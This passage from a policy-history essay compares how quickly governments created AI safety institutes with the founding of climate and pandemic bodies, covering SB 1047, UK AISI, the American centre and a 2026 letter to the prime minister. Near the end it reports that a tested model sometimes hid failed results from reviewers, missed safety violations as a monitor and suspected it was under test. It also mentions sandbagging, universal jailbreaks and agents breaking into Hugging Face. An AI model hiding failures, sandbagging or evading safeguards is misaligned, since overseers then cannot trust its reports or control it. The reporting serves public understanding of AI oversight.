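AI companies supported the new bodies. The leading ones promised the Taskforce access to their models, and Clark (2023), in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, publicly offered it advice less than three weeks after Hogarth's appointment. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Taskforce would test. He thought Britain might have unusual influence over AI, partly because it could act as a bridge between the United States and the European Union.

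This support helped ministers because the testing unit had no legal powers and could have done little if companies had refused to hand over their models. The companies' own warnings also made it easier for ministers to justify acting. Sunak said in October that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

Companies had several reasons to favour government testing. Some executives were probably worried about what they were building. Government testers could give a company useful information, particularly about weapons, where officials know things that engineers do not. A good result might also reassure customers, and the tests imposed no legal duties. The Centre for Future Generations reports that some companies said they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it had been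 first.

A less generous reading is that companies supported research because it postponed regulation. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that lawmakers should learn what AI was before they "charge head first into over-regulating". This is a reasonable point, but some American agencies had backed a climate assessment to buy time. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive wants lawmakers to understand AI or wants to delay regulation, and the same executive could want both.

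Most critics in 2023 wanted different priorities, and some wanted more regulation, but they had no power to stop ministers from hiring researchers. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Mozilla and Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter complaining that the summit neglected harms such as predictive policing and had sidelined civil society. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that too much attention to existential risk could hold back open-source AI and leave a few large companies in control.

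### Oil companies before and after the IPCC

Climate policy, by contrast, faced organised opposition from the fossil fuel industry. In June 1989 sixteen organisations formed the Global Climate Coalition as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group. Two years later it had 79 members. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up almost half of the membership on average, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) represented all the major oil companies.

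The Coalition argued mainly that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that the United States should not act without other countries. It commissioned economic studies, testified before Congress and monitored the IPCC. At the 1992 Rio conference, where governments signed the climate convention, it handed out a video claiming that more carbon dioxide would help feed the hungry. Its recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 was $8.3 million, a small sum for industries of that size. Brulle concludes that the Coalition played an important role in obstructing action on climate change in the United States and internationally.

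But the Coalition first met seven months after the IPCC did, so it cannot have delayed the panel. According to research that Brulle cites, industry created the Coalition in response to Hansen's testimony, which industry considered very alarmist. Companies had also just seen the Montreal Protocol force cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and wanted to avoid similar cuts in carbon emissions. The opposition was largely a reaction to governments starting to take climate change seriously.

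Historians disagree about what the industry was doing earlier. *Losing Earth*, the journalist Nathaniel Rich's account of the 1980s, dates the coordinated effort to confuse the public to the end of 1989. Rich thinks that before then, some of the largest oil companies tried in good faith to understand the problem. There is some evidence for this. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon’s Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too*, the API and the largest oil companies ran a task force from 1979 to 1983 to follow climate research.

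Franta's *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* shows that the API was saying something different in public. In February 1980 the Stanford engineer John Laurmann told the task force that, on current trends, warming would reach 2.5 °C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5 °C by 2067, with catastrophic global effects. Six months later, the API published a booklet on energy policy which suggested that burning much more coal would be safe. It cited the astronomer Carl Sagan among the scientists who were unworried about carbon dioxide. But Sagan and his co-authors had written that deforestation and spreading deserts could offset only part of the warming, and that changes of one or two degrees had profound consequences for people.

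Franta discloses that he has been a consulting expert in climate litigation, but the booklet is still clear evidence against Rich's date. It is much weaker evidence about why governments waited, because it does not show that any official changed a decision, and the federal carbon dioxide research programme continued regardless.

A better candidate is the World Coal Study, which fossil fuel companies helped fund. Its director, Carroll Wilson, lobbied President Carter in 1980 to have the leading industrial countries triple their coal production within a decade. When told this was unrealistic, he suggested doubling it, and the G7 adopted his recommendation that year. Leaders who had just agreed to burn more coal had little reason to ask for an international assessment of its effects on the climate. This may help explain why nobody with enough influence asked for one between the Charney report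 and Villach. But Wilson was campaigning for coal, and nothing in Franta's account suggests that he or the API fought a proposal for a climate body.

The response on ozone was quick even though manufacturers fought hard, which is another reason for doubt. Industry opposition seems to be a much bigger obstacle to restrictions than to committees.

### California's SB 1047

If that is right, AI companies should have become less friendly when someone proposed binding duties. A test came in February 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction.

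The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and later pay for outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a company that broke the rules if its model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Early versions would also have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state government to oversee the rules. Unlike the institutes in London and Washington, it would have had legal force behind it.

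OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed compulsory duties. In August OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Yet a few weeks earlier it had endorsed a Senate bill to give the American institute a permanent legal basis. On 29 August, as the California legislature was finishing its votes, the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let it test their new models before release.

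Some companies behaved differently. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying it focused on the largest models whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings.

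This test is imperfect, because a company could sincerely want federal rules and still oppose a state law, and start-ups and some academics opposed the bill for their own reasons. No one can know how much the companies' lobbying influenced Newsom, either. Anthropic endorsed a lighter Californian law the following year, so at least one company accepted some binding duties. But most of the large companies seem to have stopped tolerating regulation roughly at the point where someone could take them to court.

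AI companies favour voluntary measures, as the Global Climate Coalition did during the treaty negotiations. The important difference is that the API reassured the public about the danger after hearing a private warning, while the heads of several AI companies warned the public themselves.

### Rivalry among governments

Governments also wanted to get ahead of one another. In April 2023, British ministers said the Taskforce would make the country "globally competitive" and help it become a science and technology superpower by 2030. In October, Sunak claimed that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country and doing far more to protect its people. He also expected a reputation for safe AI to attract jobs and investment.

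Politicians boast about most things they fund, so speeches like these are weak evidence of motive. The United States announced its own institute on the first day of Sunak's summit, and that timing is somewhat better evidence. Rivalry probably made governments announce institutes sooner. It could equally have made them avoid anything that might slow their own companies, so it encouraged safety bodies only because these bodies required so little of anyone.

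### How well the explanations fit

A good explanation should fit the slow cases as well as the fast one.

| Factor | Climate change | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law needed | True of the IPCC | True of emergency units, but not of BARDA or OPPR | True of the British and American institutes |
| A design to copy | Partly, from a weather experiment | Yes for HERA, but unused until COVID-19 | Yes, from vaccines and climate |
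| Little industry opposition | Organised opposition came after the IPCC | Little opposition, but long waits | Companies in favour |
| Rivalry to lead | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Clear in speeches and timing |

Of these explanations, the ease of founding a body without a law fits the cases best. It distinguishes the pandemic units set up quickly from those set up slowly, and it is consistent with how fast the IPCC followed Villach once governments wanted it. It cannot explain why governments started to want such a body. A British minister could have set up a small AI risk unit as easily in 2016 as in 2023, but none did in 2016.

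Borrowed designs probably saved the British Taskforce some weeks or months, but the IPCC's example did not make the UN's AI panel hold its first meeting any sooner.

Lack of opposition ranks third among the explanations, although people often cite it first. Hardly anyone lobbies against preparing for pandemics, yet governments took decades to set up bodies to do it. A task force on ozone formed within months despite determined opposition. AI companies' attitude mattered more than these cases suggest, because the institutes needed access to the companies' models to test them. That attitude also helps explain why governments gave the institutes so little legal power.

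Rivalry comes last because it is clearly visible only in the case of AI, and mostly after Britain had already moved.

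## What the bodies can do and whether they last

Because the British and American governments founded their AI institutes without new laws, neither institute can compel a company to do anything, and a later government could close either one without the legislature's approval. In the three years since, UK AISI has become a substantial research organisation, while its American counterpart has lost its permanent head and stopped publishing its findings. A body founded quickly can still last. The IPCC opened three years after the Villach conference and has lasted for 38 years.

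### What UK AISI does

UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). That is about three times as many staff as it had after its first year. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

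For most tests, a developer gives the institute early access to a model. Researchers give the model tasks relevant to misuse, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and try to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. They report the weaknesses they find to the developer so it can fix them before release. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director at the time, reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different requests.

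The institute also looks for ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so makes the result unreliable. It has built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments, companies and academics now use.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the institute or its own department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective, but they rely on DSIT's report for the vulnerabilities the institute found. A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't show how much safer the models became, since a developer's own testers might have found the same ones. Comparing models the institute tested before release with similar models it didn't test would be more informative.

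The British institute's budget is about $80 million a year. This is calculated from an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British amount. In November 2026 the British government announced another £500 million, but that money will also fund work on cyber defences and on protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

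### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child abuse images.

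The institute's work changed less than its name. It had been testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks since 2023, and Hogarth's progress report that September hardly mentioned bias. The institute also kept studying some social questions. In 2025 it published a study in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, of how AI persuades people, and in June 2026 it published a benchmark based on how people try to find out whether they are talking to a machine.

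Critics had complained that the first institutes neglected bias, and leaving it out was now official policy. The new name probably also helped diplomatically, since the Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety and most of the companies whose models Britain wanted to test were American. The timing fits this explanation, but Kyle did not give it as his reason.

### Seventeen days without access

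The institute's agreements with the main developers are voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that ministers would need legislation to give it that power.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

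Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

The White House then reversed its position, as the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. That day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the report of the reversal.

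The interruption was short, but an institute that tests models before release has only a few weeks to test each one, so even a short interruption can make it miss a model. The episode also showed that the companies' goodwill is not enough, because a foreign government can overrule them. A British law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would not fully solve this problem, because a company could release the model everywhere else, or its own government could forbid it to comply.

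Dependence on the companies may also affect what the institute is willing to publish about them, though there is little direct evidence of this. Personal connections are easier to document. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the Taskforce's first advisory board, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford does not run UK AISI, but few people in Britain know frontier AI well, and the same people tend to advise both the government and the companies.

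### The American institute's three names

The American institute opened under President Biden as US AISI. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to be the companies' main contact in government, to test for national security risks, and to guard against foreign rules that would burden American firms. It kept testing models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

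The centre has survived all this with very little money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The committee postponed the debate over funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The disagreement over the amount matters less than it seems, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend,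 and Congress has to provide the money in a separate bill.

The House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre still received $10 million a year and had other problems as well:

- **Leadership.** The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, has been acting director since.
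- **Publications.** The centre stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.
- **Independence.** The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. This comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders will struggle to check for political interference while the centre publishes nothing. The White House has been secretive too. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI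 models remains hidden* (2026). That month, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) criticised the administration's approach to these models as "ad hoc and unpredictable".

The centre's decline counts against the idea that bodies such as BARDA last because they have regular work and outside clients. CAISI has both, since companies release new models all year and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. CAISI is also in the Commerce Department, whereas OPPR, which lost its staff after the same change of president, is in the White House. But Biden's administration opened both bodies, and Trump's inherited them.

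Both prime ministers since Sunak have kept UK AISI, including Keir Starmer, who came from the opposing party. Labour and the Conservatives agreed about the institute, so nobody yet knows how it would fare under a government that disliked it.

Putting CAISSI into law would make it harder to abolish, but OPPR shows that a law cannot make a president appoint anyone. A large budget with its own line in an appropriations bill might protect it better, because members of Congress would notice if the money went unspent.

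### The letter of 29 November 2026

UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline. Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day, when he appeared before a committee of MPs. The institute released it as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

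The letter is mainly about companies using AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965 is an extreme version of it. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the directors cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. They also cited OpenAI's calculation that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

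The directors argued that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much more capable models. They also argued that as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, development will probably speed up and people will have less time to check it. They concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with serious consequences.

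The directors wrote that they believed this but "remain highly uncertain". Burnham repeated the qualification to MPs but went on to say that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The directors gave no probability or date, so their warning is less precise than the Charney report's range for warming. AI researchers also have no equation for how well people can oversee an AI system.

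Faisal reports that in the institute's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. This is a problem for companies that hope to use AI systems to check one another. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

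The institute also measures the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own, based on the time a human expert would need. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length was doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. This raises the yearly growth from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since February are improving faster still.

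Burnham responded with a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so, like the Taskforce of April 2023, it does not count as a dedicated body for AI risk. Its members are also ministers, who can settle disputes between departments but cannot test AI models.

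Burnham also asked other countries to agree on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but he did not propose to compel them to do anything.

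### When the government's own body gives the warning

The people warning about AI in 2014 were outside government and trying to get in, but in 2026 the warning came from civil servants employed to look for the danger. They had tested models that most outside scientists could not examine before release, and a prime minister could not easily dismiss them as campaigners. That is a worthwhile result of the money Britain has spent since 2023.

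Their position could also bias the institutes in two ways. An institute that reports a growing danger can expect a larger budget. The CDC was in this position in 1976, when its own experts recommended the swine flu campaign it then ran. An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to avoid offending them. These biases push in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel out. The letter's measurements of Astra are more persuasive than its forecast partly because other researchers could repeat them once the model was public, although companies can change a model after release.

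A government body can also keep its findings from the public in a way that an independent scientist cannot. Burnham chose to publish the letter. CAISSI may have found similar things about the same models, but nobody outside government can know.

The warning also makes delay harder to excuse. Ministers could say in 2016 that few experts took AI risk seriously, and in 2023 that they needed to understand the technology before passing laws. Three years later, the institute they founded to understand it has told them that current safety techniques may not be enough. Better warnings cannot by themselves make governments act faster, however. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as saying that she is kept awake by how slowly governments respond compared with the pace of the technology.

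### Why the IPCC has lasted

The IPCC is now working on its seventh full assessment, with 195 member governments and a small secretariat in Geneva. CAISSI's $10 million a year is tiny beside the British institute's budget but slightly more than the IPCC receives in contributions. A body that mostly reads other people's research can clearly survive on a small budget, but that is much harder for one that has to hire engineers and run expensive models.

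The rule that governments must agree on the wording has probably helped the panel survive, though in 1988 it looked likely to cause paralysis. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and one that has approved a summary finds it hard to reject the findings later. The process is slow, and oil-exporting countries have often used it to soften sentences.

The panel has also made serious mistakes. Its 2007 assessment claimed, with no sound scientific basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010, governments asked an international council of science academies to review the panel, and then adopted stricter rules on errors and conflicts of interest.

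On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. For the IPCC, this means American officials stop taking part and the government stops paying. The administration had already kept its delegates away from an IPCC session in China in February 2025, and NASA had ended a contract for staff who supported the panel's working group on cutting emissions.

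With the American withdrawal, the panel loses its largest funder to date, and the American government gives up its say over the summaries. American scientists can still write for the reports, and a group of universities has nominated authors in the government's place. Other governments covered much of the gap when Trump first cut American funding in 2017. The panel's members also disagree about when to finish the seventh assessment, a dispute that began before the withdrawal and that they failed to settle at several sessions up to October 2025.

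The IPCC did not close when its most powerful member left, whereas UK AISI and CAISI can each be closed by a single government. One drawback of this protection was slower work, and the panel could not have tested a new product within weeks of its release. Governments may well need both a fast technical unit and a durable international panel, because the two are useful for different things.

### From the warning to binding rules

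A second interval runs from the organised warning to the first binding rules, meaning treaties or laws that impose duties because of the named risk. Each figure is again the difference between the two calendar years.

| Organised warning | Rule | Adopted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: Villach, 1985 | UN climate convention | 1992 (7 years) | 1994 (9 years) |
| Climate: Villach, 1985 | Kyoto Protocol | 1997 (12) | 2005 (20) |
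| Pandemics: *Emerging Infections*, 1992 | Revised International Health Regulations | 2005 (13) | 2007 (15) |
| AI: *Superintelligence*, 2014 | EU AI Act | 2024 (10) | 2026 (12), for enforcement on general-purpose models |
| AI: *Superintelligence*, 2014 | California's SB 53 | 2025 (11) | 2026 (12) |
| AI: *Superintelligence*, 2014 | New York's RAISE Act | 2025 (11) | Due 2027 (13) |
| AI: *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Illinois's SB 315 | 2026 (12) | Due 2027 (13) |

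Governments do not appear to have legislated on AI especially quickly. The AI laws took longer than the climate convention, less time than the health regulations, and about as long as the Kyoto Protocol took to adopt. This comparison again depends on the starting date. Governments adopted the AI laws in six to eight years if organised warning about AI began in 2018. The climate convention took 13 years if organised warning about climate change began with the Charney report in 1979.

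The climate convention is a treaty that nearly every country joined, while the AI laws cover the European Union and three American states. The EU's limits on carbon emissions are a closer match for its AI Act. Governments agreed on the EU's emissions trading system in 2003, 18 years after Villach, so AI rules came much faster by that comparison. But Finland began taxing fuels according to their carbon content in 1990, five years after Villach, which is a shorter gap than for any comparable AI law.

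On treaties alone, AI is behind the other two fields. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no treaty yet covers the loss of control that the November letter described.

For pandemics, the interval is arguably negative, because governments already had binding sanitary conventions in the nineteenth century.

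AI is also ahead when measured from the event that made each risk prominent. The EU adopted its AI Act about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The new health regulations came about two years after the spread of SARS, and the climate convention came four years after Hansen's testimony. But the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so ChatGPT's release helped governments finish and expand work they had already started, as SARS had with the health regulations.

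### What the AI laws require

The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office was the slowest of the early AI bodies to recruit, but the Commission can now compel companies to do what UK AISI can only request.

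California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law also requires a framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws mostly leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. In that respect they resemble the 1992 climate convention, which made countries report their emissions but set no binding limits. Industrial countries later agreed to binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol, promising to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew before anyone could hold it to its target. AI has no equivalent limit, such as a level of dangerous ability above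 which every company must stop.

Britain, which had the first AI safety institute, still has no law of this kind. In September Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A month later the Cabinet Office said the government would consider how companies should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of the rules around a cyber security bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Neither statement included a right for UK AISI to see a model.

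The United States has no federal law of this kind either. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but his administration otherwise relies on a voluntary pact and, in his words, "tremendous self-policing". Roll Call reports that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader bill, which would establish the American centre in law, add rules on the safety of frontier models and override many state AI laws. If it passed in that form, the centre would be more secure, but some duties that companies now face could disappear.
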